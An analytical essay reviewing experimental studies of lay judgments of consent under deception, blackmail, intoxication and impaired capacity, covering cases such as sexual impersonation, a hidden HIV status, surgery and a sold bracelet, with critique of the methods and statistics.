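Participants gave lower consent ratings when the woman was blackmailed than when she was lied to, and this doesn't seem to be mainly because they thought blackmail was worse. To find a lie and a threat that people considered about equally wrong, Sommers first asked 100 other people to rate the wrongness of ten things a man might do to get a woman to sleep with him. They gave 92 out of 100 to lying about being married and 91 to threatening to spread her secret, so Sommers used these two. She also asked the study's participants how wrong Kevin's behaviour was. Adjusting for their answers reduced the difference in consent ratings only from 44 points to 43.

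The participants' comments suggest they were thinking about whether Ann had a choice. One who read about the lie wrote that false information "doesn't remove Ann's freedom of choice", while another who read about the blackmail asked, "what choice did she have?" Several said that in the deception case Kevin had not forced her. They seemed to mean more than physical force, since others used the same word about the threat to reveal her secret.

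The same people answered six further questions, which offer the best evidence on what the word "consent" meant to them:

| Did Ann ... | After the lie | After the threat |
|---|---|---|
| have sex of her own free will? | 84 | 30 |
| freely choose to have sex? | 83 | 30 |
| willingly have sex? | 84 | 28 |
| voluntarily have sex? | 85 | 33 |
| give Kevin permission? | 82 | 57 |
| let Kevin have sex with her? | 83 | 57 |

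Many participants were willing to say that Ann let Kevin have sex with her under threat, but they were much less willing to say that she consented. Letting someone do something comes close to assent, so participants seem to see consent as closer to free choice than to saying yes.

However, participants judged giving permission much as they judged letting. This matters for later research by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, who used three items to measure judgments of valid consent. One was whether the doctor "had Marvin's permission", and some people may agree with it merely because Marvin said yes. The item about whether his yes "didn't count as consent" is safer, because people have to distinguish the yes from the consent to answer it.

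Sommers then ran a second version of the study with 151 people, adding a story in which Ann agrees to sleep with Kevin after he buys her drinks until she is slurring her words and can hardly stand. On a 1–7 scale, participants' agreement that the sex was consensual averaged 5.5 for the lie, 3.9 for the drinking and 3.2 for the blackmail. Their agreement that Kevin raped Ann averaged 1.8 for the lie and just over 4 for each of the others. Participants were also less inclined to punish him for the lie, averaging 3.1, compared with 4.4 for the drinking and 4.8 for the blackmail.

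Participants were not just repeating what they knew of the law, because many were stricter about blackmail than most American jurisdictions, which do not count sex obtained by a non-physical threat as rape. They were less strict about drunkenness than Sommers suggests when she says that laypeople largely agree that incapacitation invalidates consent. They saw less consent in drunkenness than after a lie, but their average rating of 3.9, almost exactly at the midpoint, does not show that they generally saw none.

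These results seem to rule out the idea that participants meant bare assent, but they do not quite show that participants meant valid consent. Participants might have used "consent" for the state of mind of someone who goes along with something willingly and without pressure. A deceived person can be in this state but a blackmailed person can't, so this usage would produce the same pattern of ratings. Saying that Ann consented would then describe only her state of mind and imply nothing about what Kevin was permitted to do.

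The punishment ratings count against this. People judged Kevin's two tactics equally wrong when they considered them separately, but were less willing to punish him for the sex when he had lied. The natural explanation is that they thought Ann's agreement made a moral difference when Kevin lied but not when he used the other tactic. Sommers's fourth study is also relevant because it includes a lie that most people think defeats consent, even though the victim is fully willing at the time.

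### Blaming the victim

Some participants thought the deceived person should have been more careful. One wrote that Marvin was "a big boy" who should have called his insurance company himself, and another that Ann could have asked around about whether Kevin was married. Psychologists have often found that people look for ways victims brought misfortune on themselves, perhaps because believing that the world is fair is comforting. Participants might therefore be saying "she consented" when they mean that what happened was partly her fault.

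Sommers replies that this would not explain why people treat lies differently from threats and drunkenness. Ann could also be blamed for telling Kevin an embarrassing secret, or for getting drunk at a party, but participants generally saw less consent in those cases.

This reply is reasonable but incomplete. The deceived Ann could still have checked Kevin's story when she made her decision, whereas the blackmailed Ann could no longer take back the secret when she made hers. People might blame someone more for failing to use an opportunity she still had, in which case victim-blaming would predict the difference Sommers found. A better test would be to ask participants how much they blame Ann and see whether this accounts for their answers about consent.

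Some people also count their own deceived agreement as consent. One participant said that a doctor had once lied to him about whether a procedure was covered. He had been angry and thought he might have had grounds to sue, but he wrote, "I still consented to the procedure of my own free will."

### What the ratings can support

The average near 50 in Allison's story reflects sharp disagreement about whether she consented to sex with Rafael, rather than a shared view that she half-consented. The standard deviation was 42, and the largest it could be on this scale is about 50, when half the participants choose 0 and the other half choose 100. Participants were also sharply divided about Sophia, whose average was 42 with a standard deviation of 43. In Ellen's story, too, the answers gathered towards the ends of the scale, but far more of them were at the top.

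The groups were also small. With 52 people and answers this spread out, the margin of error on the HIV average is about plus or minus 12 points. That is precise enough to show that the HIV lie differs from the lie about marriage, but not to rank most of the other stories. For instance, the difference between one story's average of 73 and another's of 82 doesn't show that people care more about lies in research than about lies in police searches.

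Sommers claims that most laypeople think consent is compatible with fraud. This holds for most of her stories, but not for the HIV story, where opinion was split, or the bunion operation, where the average was below the midpoint and most participants called the operation battery. She acknowledges that between an eighth and a half of her respondents disagreed, depending on the story. So even where a clear majority finds consent, a substantial minority may agree with the philosophers.

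The three studies also lack a case in which someone agrees after being told the truth. Participants rated a deceived yes above a refusal and above a yes given under threat, but we don't know how it compares with a yes given after hearing the truth. If Ellen's consent would have been rated 98 had Frank really been single, then a score of 77 would mean that his lie weakened it somewhat. "Compatible with consent" could describe either a lie that makes no difference or a lie that weakens consent without destroying it.

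It is unclear whether people would stand by their answers on reflection, because each participant in the third study read about either the lie or the threat and never compared them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) in which comparing cases changed people's answers. Participants read about a farm owner who decides not to put up flood barriers. In one version there is no flood, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. People who read the second version thought a flood had been objectively more likely than people who read the first did. The difference disappeared when other participants saw both endings, and Kneer and Skoczeń concluded that the original answers reflected a mistake in applying the concept of probability.

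People who saw Kevin's lie next to his threat might decide that neither left the decision to Ann, or they might find the difference between the two even more obvious. Either result would help show whether their leniency towards deception is part of their concept of consent or a mistake they would correct.

All participants were in the United States. The median age was usually in the early thirties in the Mechanical Turk samples but 47 in the national sample, so the result does not seem to depend on asking young people. Sommers found no consistent differences by gender, age, ethnicity, education or income. Older people saw more consent in several stories, and better educated people saw less in several others. But she checked five characteristics across more than two dozen stories, so some apparent differences would turn up by chance.

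### Evidence from elsewhere

An independent replication of these three studies would make the findings considerably more secure, as would a sample from another country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of consent includes neither, and the two papers it cites on the lay concept were both written or co-written by Sommers. Sommers's list of publications includes several later experiments on consent but no direct replication of these studies, though it would not include replications by other people.

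The closest human evidence concerns people who are told too little. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs to research* describes an experiment in which participants read about Jane, who agrees to donate her eggs. The researchers varied whether she received specific information, broad information or none. Participants rated the validity of her consent at an average of 6.5, 5.8 and 4.9 respectively on a 1–7 scale.

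Laypeople's judgments of consent therefore depend partly on what a person knows, at least in this setting. Even with no information, the average remained above the midpoint, which fits the suggestion that people think ignorance can weaken consent without defeating it. But nobody lied to Jane, and a lie might have a different effect from silence.

A British survey, reported in Centre for Women's Justice's *Major new survey many people still unclear what rape is* (2018), found that a third of people think it isn't usually rape if a man pressures a woman into sex without physical violence. Almost a quarter said that sex without consent in a long-term relationship is usually not rape. The survey did not ask about deception, so it does not show whether British people would agree with Sommers's participants. It does show that many people do not equate rape with sex without consent, so some of the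 60% who said that Rafael did not rape Allison may also have thought that she did not consent.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes a "silicon replication" of one of Sommers's later experiments, using 202 personas simulated by language models instead of people. The results are evidence about how well models imitate human judgments, but they can't replace a new human sample. A model might also have learned the published result from its training data.

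Most published criticism concerns the use of lay judgments in legal philosophy generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Felipe Jiménez, who warns against replacing the insights of legal practice with survey data, and Julie Dickson, who opposes adopting lay views wholesale. Kenneth Himma would allow such data only to supplement traditional philosophy. These are objections to drawing conclusions about law from lay views, and all three critics could accept that Sommers has described those views correctly.

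Sommers later stated the finding more cautiously. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) begins from the observation that ordinary people think some lies about important facts defeat consent and others do not.

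## Which lies laypeople think defeat consent

Most people think the victim of a lie about being married still consented, but they are divided over a lie about HIV. Something about the lie must explain the difference. To find it, Sommers first considered why people think consent survives any lie at all, since several plausible explanations would apply equally to every lie.

### Two explanations that fail

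Perhaps people blame the victim for being taken in. If so, they should see more consent when the victim could have discovered the truth more easily. The comparison with blackmail didn't settle this, and comparing one lie with another is a better test. It also bears on a version of the idea that Sommers calls efficient deterrence, in which people might count a gullible person's agreement as consent so that others learn to be careful.

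Another possibility is that people care about what the victim felt. One participant called Kevin's lie horribly wrong but added that "at that moment, given what she knew", Ann wanted to have sex with him. On this view, consent is something like wholehearted wanting, which would explain why people saw more consent after Kevin's lie than after his threat. Many legal philosophers reject a similar position, that rape is wrong because of what it is like to undergo it, but laypeople might still hold it. This view of consent predicts that no successful lie should defeat consent, because a victim who believes the lie is as eager as if it were true.

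Sommers dismisses some simpler explanations using evidence she already had. Participants saw less consent when someone bought another person drinks in the hope of sex, which is also common, so people don't seem to excuse lies just because lies are common. Participants also distinguished Sophia's agreeing after being deceived from her refusing in the bunion story, even though she had nothing in writing in either version. Doubts about whether a victim could prove what she was told therefore don't seem to explain the results either.

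### The twin brother

In her fourth study, Sommers gave 152 participants one of three stories about a woman called Alexandra. In one, Alexandra spends the night with Mike, who lives with his identical twin, Barry. While Mike is out getting coffee the next morning, Barry gets into bed with her, pretending to be Mike. When she wakes up, he asks whether she wants to have sex, and she says yes because she thinks he is Mike.

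In the other two stories, which have no twin, Alexandra has spent the night with Barry after he lied to her, about having HIV in one story and about being married in the other. He goes out for coffee, comes back to bed and asks the same question, and she says yes. In all three stories, participants rated how far she had consented to "sex with the person who got into her bed in the morning", and how far that person had raped her.

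| What Alexandra was wrong about | Mean consent rating (0–100) | Mean rape rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the man was | 26 | 73 |
| Whether he had HIV | 46 | 34 |
| Whether he was married | 79 | 5 |

These differences are large. Which story people read accounts for about a quarter of the variation in consent ratings and about half of the variation in rape ratings.

Alexandra is equally willing in every version, so wholehearted wanting cannot explain why most people thought she had not consented to sex with the twin. Victim-blaming cannot explain it either. She might have exposed Barry's impersonation with a simple conversation, whereas his HIV status was in confidential medical records. If people were penalising carelessness, they should have seen more consent in the twin story than in the HIV story, but they saw less.

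A defender of wholehearted wanting could reply that Alexandra wanted sex with Mike and never wanted it with Barry. That is true, but in the marriage story she wanted sex with an unmarried man and didn't get that either. The defender has to explain why the man's identity is part of what she wanted while his marital status is not. They can't do this by appealing to her wants, since she had said that she would not sleep with a married man.

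In the twin story, unlike in the others, Barry climbs into bed with a sleeping woman who has never agreed to share a bed with him, so some of the rape ratings may reflect that intrusion. The wording of the question also draws attention to who the man was. Participants disagreed about whether the woman consented. Their consent ratings for this story averaged 26 with a standard deviation of 39, which is possible only if at least about one in six chose a number above 50. Even so, the gap of 53 points between the twin and the married man is too large for the wording alone to explain.

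### Essence or importance

Lawyers have long treated impersonation differently from other lies. In Idaho, it is rape if someone submits to sex believing that the other person is somebody else. A proposed revision of the Model Penal Code, which American states use as a template, would make it a felony to obtain sex by posing as someone the victim personally knows.

There are two main theories of why impersonation defeats consent. According to the essentiality theory, Barry deceived Alexandra about what the act was. An Irish court reasoned this way in 1884, when it held that the man's identity was part of the "essence" of the act. According to the materiality theory, the lie defeats consent because people care so much about whom they sleep with. Manson's suggestion that only lies about strong deal-breakers defeat consent is a version of this theory.

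Alexandra's case doesn't distinguish between them, because a sexual partner's identity is plausibly part of the act and most people also care about it more than marital status. A useful test would compare a fact that is part of the act but hardly matters to the person with one that matters a great deal but is not part of the act.

The case of Brett, the volunteer in the medical demonstration, includes both. He cares whether the students learn anything, but hardly cares whether the professor examines his abdomen or his ears. The lie about the students should undermine his consent more if importance is what matters, while the lie about his ears should undermine it more if essence is.

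In her fifth study, Sommers used this case and two others built in the same way. In one, Steve orders a $50 toy to donate to a toy drive, hoping the purchase will earn him a free trip to Europe. In the other, Amber gets a tattoo, and many of her clients belong to Oneia, an invented religion whose followers take offence at shoulder tattoos.

| Story | Lie about the act itself | Lie about something that matters more |
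|---|---|---|
| Brett's examination | The professor promises to examine his abdomen but examines his ears | The professor says the students will learn something new, but they already know it |
| Steve's purchase | The salesperson promises a bicycle but the shop sends a camera | The salesperson says the order earns travel points, but it doesn't |
| Amber's tattoo | The artist promises the Japanese word for "wisdom" but inks the Chinese one | The artist says Oneians object to tattoos on the lower back, then tattoos her shoulder |

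Each of the 604 participants read one story with one lie. They rated their agreement that "there was consent in this situation" on a seven-point scale and guessed how much the fact they read about mattered to the person. The second question was a check on the design. As intended, participants thought the facts in the right-hand column mattered more in all three stories, although the evidence was weakest for Amber.

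They nevertheless saw more consent after the lies in that column, which is the opposite of what the materiality theory predicts. They thought the lie about Brett's ears, which he hardly cared about, undermined his consent more than the lie about whether he was doing any good. The difference across the study was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind, and it did not vary significantly between an examination, a purchase and a tattoo.

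Sommers concludes that consent judgments depend on whether a lie is essential, not on how much it matters. The first claim is well supported, but the study's design can't establish the second. In every story, the essential lie was also the less important one, so if importance does weaken consent, it would have reduced the measured effect of essence. Essence outweighed importance in these three stories, but importance may still have had some effect. Testing this would require trivial and serious lies of both kinds, such as one in which a professor promises to examine Brett's ears but instead examines a part of his body that he would never let students see.

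The HIV story gives some reason to think that judgments of consent depend on how important the lie is. Alexandra had sex with the man she thought she was with in both versions, but the consent ratings differed by 33 points depending on whether he was hiding HIV or a marriage. Either many people think an infection changes what the act is, or they are responding to something besides the act's essence.

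The study also does not test the most serious deal-breakers. Few people care about travel points as much as Manson's devout woman cares about her partner's religion. None of the three stories even states that the person would have refused had they known the truth.

A simpler account of participants' judgments is that laypeople might think consent survives any lie but covers only what the person agreed to. Brett agreed to an examination of his abdomen, not his ears, so when the professor examined his ears, there was no consent for the lie to invalidate. Lawyers explain fraud in the factum in much the same way. This account would explain why people who are so strict about Brett's ears are so lenient about Frank's wife. It is close to Tilton and Ichikawa's view that a deceived person can validly consent, but to something other than what happened.

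*The Generative Reasonable Person* repeated this comparison on language models, using a fresh session for each story so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The models showed the same reversal, rating some lies as more important to the victim but less damaging to consent. Across the paper's three replications, however, the models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much they matter, so the result provides little evidence about the size of the effect in people.

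### What makes a feature essential

The essentiality theory is supposed to explain why people think a lie about the body part defeats consent to Brett's examination. That judgment therefore can't also be the reason for calling the choice of body part essential and the examination's usefulness to the students inessential. If "essential" just means "such that a lie about it defeats consent", the theory is true by definition and could never make a wrong prediction.

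Arizona's sexual assault statute covers cases in which the victim "is intentionally deceived as to the nature of the act", but this wording does not settle whether hiding a sexually transmitted infection counts. Stephen Schulhofer, a legal scholar who has worked on revising the Model Penal Code, argues that a person who hides such an infection conceals the nature of the physical contact. The participants who thought that Allison had consented to sex with Rafael, who hid his HIV from her, seem to have disagreed. Judging by their comments, they thought that the act was sex and that she had knowingly agreed to it, although she had not agreed to the exposure to HIV. Sommers warns that if a legislature borrowed Arizona's wording to punish people like Rafael, many jurors would be unwilling to apply it.

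*Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* therefore looks for a way to measure essence without relying on the idea of consent. It takes two tests from cognitive science, where researchers study how people represent actions through their reactions to ordinary phrases.

The "by" test relies on the word usually working in only one direction. A man can turn on a light by flipping a switch, but he can't flip the switch by turning on the light. Philosophers disagree about whether he has performed two actions or one action with two descriptions. Either way, people understand flipping the switch as more basic, and turning on the light as something he does by flipping it.

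Brett's story shows how this could separate the two kinds of lie. The professor teaches the students by examining Brett's abdomen, not the other way round, so a lie about the teaching leaves the examination as Brett understood it. Examining his ears instead replaces the examination itself. Frank's lie would also leave consent intact, because he commits adultery by sleeping with Ellen and doesn't sleep with her by committing adultery.

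The "basically doing" test identifies an action by the description that best captures what someone is up to. If a man flips a switch, lights up the hall and wakes the dog, we would naturally say he is basically turning on the light. That description gives the gist of his action, not the lowest-level account of it. In Brett's case, the test could easily give the wrong answer, because the professor is basically giving a demonstration to students whichever part of Brett he examines, and the body part is a detail on that description.

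The chapter finds that the "by" test predicts people's judgments of consent and the "basically doing" test does not. So the essentiality theory can avoid circularity, because a question about how actions fit together, with no mention of consent, helps predict which lies people think defeat consent. Words such as "essence", "core" and "nature" suggest the main point of an activity, but people don't seem to go by that. Brett's main point in volunteering was to help students learn, yet people thought a lie about that undermined his consent less. They seem to judge his consent by what was done to him and treat its purpose as a separate matter.

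This is progress, but the "by" test does not obviously cover every case. Rafael exposed Allison to HIV by having sex with her, just as Frank committed adultery by having sex with Ellen. In this simple form, the test treats infection and adultery alike, as things done by means of an act the woman agreed to, but participants judged them differently. With only two tests, there is also some risk that one fits the known results by luck. The best check would be to use it to predict judgments about new lies before asking anyone about them.

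### One list for everyone

Sommers criticizes the concept of consent she uncovered as "hegemonic, not pluralistic", because it applies one standard of what a person needs to know to everybody, whatever they care about. Brett volunteered his afternoon because of the good it would do, but the people judging his consent gave more weight to a fact he didn't care about than to that good.

This complaint is serious because the point of consent is supposed to be that people can act on their own priorities. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion for reasons his doctors think are mistaken, and they have to respect his refusal. On Dougherty's argument about deal-breakers, a person's reasons for agreeing deserve the same respect. If Sommers is right, ordinary people give much more protection to the Witness's refusal than they would to his agreement.

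Stating a condition isn't always enough to make laypeople think that a lie about it defeats consent. Emily told John that her consent depended on his Zika test, and participants still leaned towards calling the sex consensual. Sophia's lower rating is at best weak evidence that stating a condition helps.

The evidence for a single fixed list is indirect, though, because Sommers varied the lie told to Brett without varying Brett's own priorities. If the same lie were told to a Brett who had a horror of people touching his ears and to a Brett who did not mind, participants might well see less consent in the first case. The lay concept would then leave some room for individual priorities.

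The best argument for the lay view is that it makes permission predictable. Someone who asks for consent needs to be able to tell whether they have it. A surgeon can check which ankle a patient has agreed to let him cut, but he cannot check every belief and preference that led the patient to agree. If any of these could void the agreement, even a scrupulous surgeon would never be sure he was allowed to operate.

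Research on rules suggests that people value this kind of clarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) on a rule against vehicles in a park, whose purpose is to keep visitors safe. Participants were more likely to find a violation when someone broke only the wording, by mounting a working truck on a pedestal as a monument, than when someone defeated only the purpose, by walking around swinging a chainsaw. In later work, laypeople relied more on the wording when researchers paid them to coordinate their answers. Consent may work similarly, since two strangers can both refer to the act as described, while only one of them may know the reasons behind a yes.

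But predictability is a poor reason to defend a liar. Marvin's surgeon lied because he knew Marvin would refuse to pay. He would not have been surprised by a rule that voided consent only when the deceiver knew, or should have known, what mattered to the other person. Bromwich and Millum's account comes close to such a rule, and it doesn't require a fixed list.

Legislators can also give people fair warning without adopting the lay concept. Sommers discusses an Iowa man, Carl Ramsey, who asked a truck driver for a lift to a party that did not exist, planning to rob him when they arrived. The state's supreme court held that this could be kidnapping, which Iowa defines as removing a person without their consent, although the driver had willingly driven the three miles. She thinks a layperson would not see this as the same offence as dragging someone away by force. She proposes that statutes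 mention deception explicitly, as Iowa's false imprisonment law already does.

Predictability matters more to bystanders. A nurse who assists at Marvin's operation can confirm which ankle he agreed to, but she doesn't know that the surgeon lied to him about his insurance. On the standard view, she is helping to cut open a man who has not validly consented. Dougherty could excuse her because she did not know, just as he excuses Candace over Stalin's skis. On the lay view she needs no excuse, because she can see for herself the facts that determine whether Marvin consented. Marvin would still have a grievance against the surgeon. *Consent and Deception* argues that deception in sex can be seriously wrong for reasons other than its effect on consent. Marvin could likewise sue over the lie even if the operation was not a battery.

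## Lay consent depends on having the capacity to choose, not on using it

Medical ethicists generally hold that consent must be autonomous. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers point out that this could mean either that a patient is able to make a considered decision or that he actually makes one. Someone who is able to work out 24 × 7 may still guess. Similarly, Marvin may be able to weigh the risks of ankle surgery but agree to it because he thinks it is his lucky day.

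The capacity in question is the ability to decide rationally, by understanding the options and choosing for relevant reasons, and authentically, by following values and desires that are really one's own. According to the exercise hypothesis, people judge consent valid only if the person actually decided in this way. According to the capacity hypothesis, it is enough that the person was able to.

Many philosophers accept something like the exercise hypothesis as an account of what consent really requires, because they think the decision itself must be rational, informed or voluntary. But people who care only about capacity might see nothing wrong with a deceived person's consent, because a lie usually undermines one decision and leaves the victim as able to reason as before.

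### A yes without any thought

In their first study, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers wrote three versions of a new story about Marvin's ankle. In each, his doctor offers him elective surgery and truthfully explains that it carries some risks but might cure his pain, and Marvin says yes. In the first version, he is an intelligent adult who thinks carefully about the pros and cons and what he really wants. In the second, he is just as capable but says yes "without thinking things through even a little bit". In the third, he is completely incapable of weighing pros and cons or of choosing by his own values, so he too says yes without thinking.

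Other participants read matching versions in which Frank asks Ellen to sleep with him, or the police ask Johnny to let them search his flat. Nobody lies in any of the stories. Each participant read one story and rated three statements about consent from 1 to 7. Two were the statements about permission and about whether the yes "didn't count as consent". The third was that the other person would be acting without consent if they went ahead. The researchers averaged the answers so that a higher score meant more valid consent.

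Among 364 participants, the average consent rating was 5.98 when the person used their capacity, 6.38 when they had it but did not use it, and 4.78 when they lacked it. Lacking capacity lowered the ratings for surgery, sex and the police search. Failing to use it did not, even though participants agreed less that saying yes was probably the right choice (4.19 on average, compared with 5.05 when the person had thought about it).

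Oddly, the careless yes scored higher than the careful one. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suspect that participants took the heavy emphasis on carelessness as a hint that the consent was defective, and gave high ratings to show that they disagreed. But the difference may not need explaining. When the researchers added back the participants they had excluded for failing a comprehension check, the two averages were almost the same, at 5.91 and 5.87.

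The mean consent rating of 4.78 fits the capacity hypothesis less well. It is above the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned towards thinking that people who could not weigh up a decision had consented. Participants recognised the incapacity, rating these people's ability to make rational decisions at only 2.35. The study therefore shows that people think incapacity weakens consent, but not that they think it rules consent out.

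### Impulse, pressure, ignorance and superstition

The first study did not specify why Marvin failed to think when he was able to, or whether surgery might have suited him anyway. The second study specified both. In one version, Marvin decided badly for one of four reasons: he acted on impulse, gave in to pushy friends, missed the doctor's explanation of critical risks and benefits because he was reading a text message, or said yes because it was the 14th and he thought 14 was his lucky number. Surgery was wrong for him, and he would have refused it if he had decided properly. In the comparison version, he overcame the same kind of obstacle, and surgery was right for him. In a third version, he lacked the relevant ability, such as impulse control.

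Average ratings from the 384 participants were 6.15 when Marvin used his capacity, 5.93 when he had it but did not use it, and 5.21 when he lacked it. The 0.22 drop for unused capacity was not statistically significant, which is striking given how much the story did to discredit Marvin's decision. But this is weak evidence that there was no effect, because the margin of error allows for a true drop of about half a point. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by a factor of just under three, which the researchers themselves call weak or anecdotal evidence.

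The result also depends on which participants are included. With everyone included, the averages were 5.67 and 5.18. This difference was clearly significant and about half as large as the drop for lacking capacity. The researchers had announced in advance that they would exclude people who failed the checks, so they did not choose the rule to suit the result. But the rule removed 55% of those who read about unused capacity and only 26% of those who read about the careful Marvin, so the remaining groups may no longer have been as similar as random assignment had made them.

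It matters why participants failed the checks. One check asked whether Marvin was able to resist impulses, and a participant could get this wrong by skimming the story or by refusing to believe it. Someone who reads that Marvin gave in to an impulse may well conclude that he could not have resisted. It is fair to exclude this participant from a test of what people think about unused capacity, because the participant thinks Marvin had no such capacity. But in real life nobody stipulates what another person was capable of, and a bad enough decision may lead observers to doubt that the person who made it had the capacity to choose.

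Of these stories, the one with the text message comes closest to deception, because Marvin agrees without knowing facts that would have made him refuse. The capacity hypothesis also did worst in this story. When Marvin was distracted but able to inform himself, the ratings looked closer to those for when he could not inform himself than to those for when he asked the doctor to repeat the explanation. Neither difference was significant, with so few people in each group. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that participants may have been thinking of informed consent, a norm specific to medicine, or that the pattern may be noise.

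The egg-donation experiment makes noise a less plausible explanation. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, ratings of Jane's consent were 1.6 points lower when she had no information than when she had specific information. That drop is larger than the one in Marvin's rating when he lacked capacity. Nothing suggests that Jane was less able to reason when she knew less. It may matter that other people had left her uninformed, whereas Marvin had only himself to blame. Since both stories are medical, they cannot show whether information matters as much when someone consents to sex or to a search.

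### Who owns the bracelet

If judgments of consent are more than a choice of words, they should affect what people think others are allowed to do. The third study tested this with a story about Jessica, who is in hospital recovering from surgery. Her friend Sam asks whether he can sell her diamond bracelet and split the money with her. He knows it is precious to her, cares only about the money and suspects she will regret agreeing. She says yes, and he sells it online to Melanie, who knows nothing of this. Depending on the version, Jessica is clear-headed and careful, clear-headed and rash, or too heavily medicated to weigh up a decision.

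Melanie is innocent, so people who say she must return the bracelet cannot be punishing her. The researchers asked whether it truly belonged to her, whether she had a duty to return it, and whether someone should force her to. For most of these questions, they told participants to assume she could get her money back.

| | Careful | Rash | Medicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica's consent was valid (1–7) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |
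| Ownership passed to Melanie (1–7) | 5.53 | 4.71 | 3.18 |
| It was acceptable for Sam to sell (1–7) | 4.14 | 2.43 | 1.61 |
| Chose Melanie as the rightful owner | 81% | 57% | 21% |

Most participants thought that a rash yes made the bracelet Melanie's, even though they thought Sam had done wrong by acting on it. Sommers's earlier participants likewise condemned liars while finding consent, but this study also asked who should have the bracelet. People who saw more consent were more willing to let Melanie keep it. Once the researchers accounted for the consent ratings, the version people had read made no significant further difference to that willingness. This fits the idea that judgments of consent drive judgments of ownership. However, the same people answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so some may have first decided who should have the bracelet and then adjusted their consent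 ratings to match.

In this study, unlike the earlier ones, failing to use capacity lowered consent ratings by about a point. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers plausibly suggest that this was because participants did not fully believe the rash Jessica was capable. Participants rated her ability to make a rational decision at 4.96, against 5.88 for the careful Jessica, though the story described that ability in the same words for both. One participant wrote that surgery itself "is a lot to handle". The researchers also allow that using one's capacity may matter directly when the person asking for consent seems to be exploiting someone.

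The medicated Jessica is the only incapable person in the three studies whose consent scored below the midpoint. The researchers point out that her incapacity was total and had an obvious cause. But participants rated her only slightly less capable of a rational decision than the incapable people in the first study (2.11 against 2.35), and rated her consent two points lower. Something besides capacity probably contributed to the low consent rating. It may have been Sam's greed, or the fact that her condition will pass, so he could have waited and asked again.

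These figures come from only 153 of the 303 participants, because the rest failed a check or wrote gibberish. Among all 303, the rash and careful versions no longer differed significantly in consent, and fewer than half chose Melanie as the owner even when Jessica had been careful. The medicated version still scored lowest on both measures. So the effect of lacking capacity appears in all three studies regardless of which participants are counted, while the effect of not using it appears in only some of the analyses.

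### From careless decisions to deceived ones

None of these stories contains a deceiver, so any conclusion about deception is an inference, which Demaree-Cotton and Sommers draw tentatively. The victims in Sommers's earlier stories could reason as well as anyone, and nobody forced them to believe the lie or stopped them from checking it. If people consider only whether someone was able to choose, and a lie doesn't impair that ability, that would explain why they so often say the victims consented.

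When the surgeon lies about the insurance, Marvin may still think hard about the operation, and his reasoning may be faultless apart from one false premise. People who accept consent given without thought can hardly reject Marvin's on the ground that he decided badly.

They could reject it because of who made the decision go wrong. In the second study, Marvin's mistakes were his own or, in one version, partly his friends', and his doctor did nothing to cause them. Bromwich and Millum, and Taylor, treat whether the deceiver controlled the decision as crucial. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers deliberately set aside interference by other people, such as coercion, and expect freedom from it to be a separate requirement of valid consent. Their results do not settle whether people would count lying as that kind of interference.

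Capacity cannot explain all of Sommers's results, so there must be some further requirement. Ann could reason perfectly well when Kevin blackmailed her, yet participants saw little consent. If a threat counted as taking away the capacity to choose, "capacity" would cover a person's options as well as their mental abilities, and the hypothesis would be harder to test. Capacity also doesn't explain why a man defeats consent by impersonating his twin but not by hiding his marriage, since Alexandra is equally capable in both stories. At most, capacity explains why a deceived person can consent to something. What they have consented to seems to depend on how people understand the act.

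Demaree-Cotton and Sommers also suggest a deeper reason why capacity might matter. Wrongdoers lose rights, such as the right not to be locked up, only if they are responsible for what they did. Perhaps people who consent likewise give up rights only if they are responsible for the decision. This would explain why medication matters and rashness does not, because we hold rash people responsible for their choices. But deception seems to be a counterexample. A cook who poisons a guest because someone told him the arsenic was salt is not to blame. If deception excuses the cook, it is unclear why Marvin should still be responsible for accepting an operation that he had to pay for himself.

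A small change to the bracelet story would test the inference. Sam could falsely tell a clear-headed Jessica that her diamonds are fake, and she could agree to sell after thinking it over. Participants would rate her consent, her ability to decide and Melanie's right to the bracelet. If they rated her like the rash Jessica, the capacity hypothesis would gain a good deal of support. If they rated her like the medicated Jessica while agreeing that her mind was clear, the capacity hypothesis could not explain their judgments about deception.

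According to the abstract of a talk about this research, published by Oxford Population Health, the findings weaken doubts about the consent of patients who were nudged, meaning steered by the way their options were presented. The abstract recommends helping patients to decide well while respecting the decisions of capable patients, however badly they decide. This recommendation is attractive, and it would stop doctors from overruling competent patients merely for deciding on a whim. But a nudge, like a lie, comes from somebody else, so the studies give little direct support to the claim about nudging.

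### Consent as acceptance of a means

In all these experiments, participants judged whether someone consented. Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025), in *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*, studied what people take a speaker to be telling them by saying "I consent". In studies with 1,232 participants in total, they presented expressions of consent in context and asked whether these sounded acceptable and what one could infer from them. They also used natural language processing (computer analysis of language).

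They found that people associate consent with the person on the receiving end of an action. For instance, it sounds natural to say that a patient consents to an operation, but odd for the surgeon to say that she consents to performing it. They also found that consent suggests instrumental desire, which is wanting something for the sake of something else. A typical patient accepts surgery in order to get well, not because she wants it for its own sake.

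Participants thought that lying to Brett about which part of him the professor would examine damaged his consent more than lying about whether students would learn anything from the examination, even though teaching them was his only reason for accepting it. This is compatible with the previous finding if saying "I consent" implies that one has some further purpose but doesn't make the permission depend on achieving it. Similarly, a person who lends a friend money for a course has still lent it if the friend learns nothing.

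Garzón and colleagues found that people reject instrumental desire as an adequate standard for sex, though they accept it elsewhere. Ordinary consent conveys that someone is willing to go along with an act for some further end, and people expect more than that of sex. They suggest that this mismatch helps explain why some scholars doubt that consent is the right moral ideal for sex.

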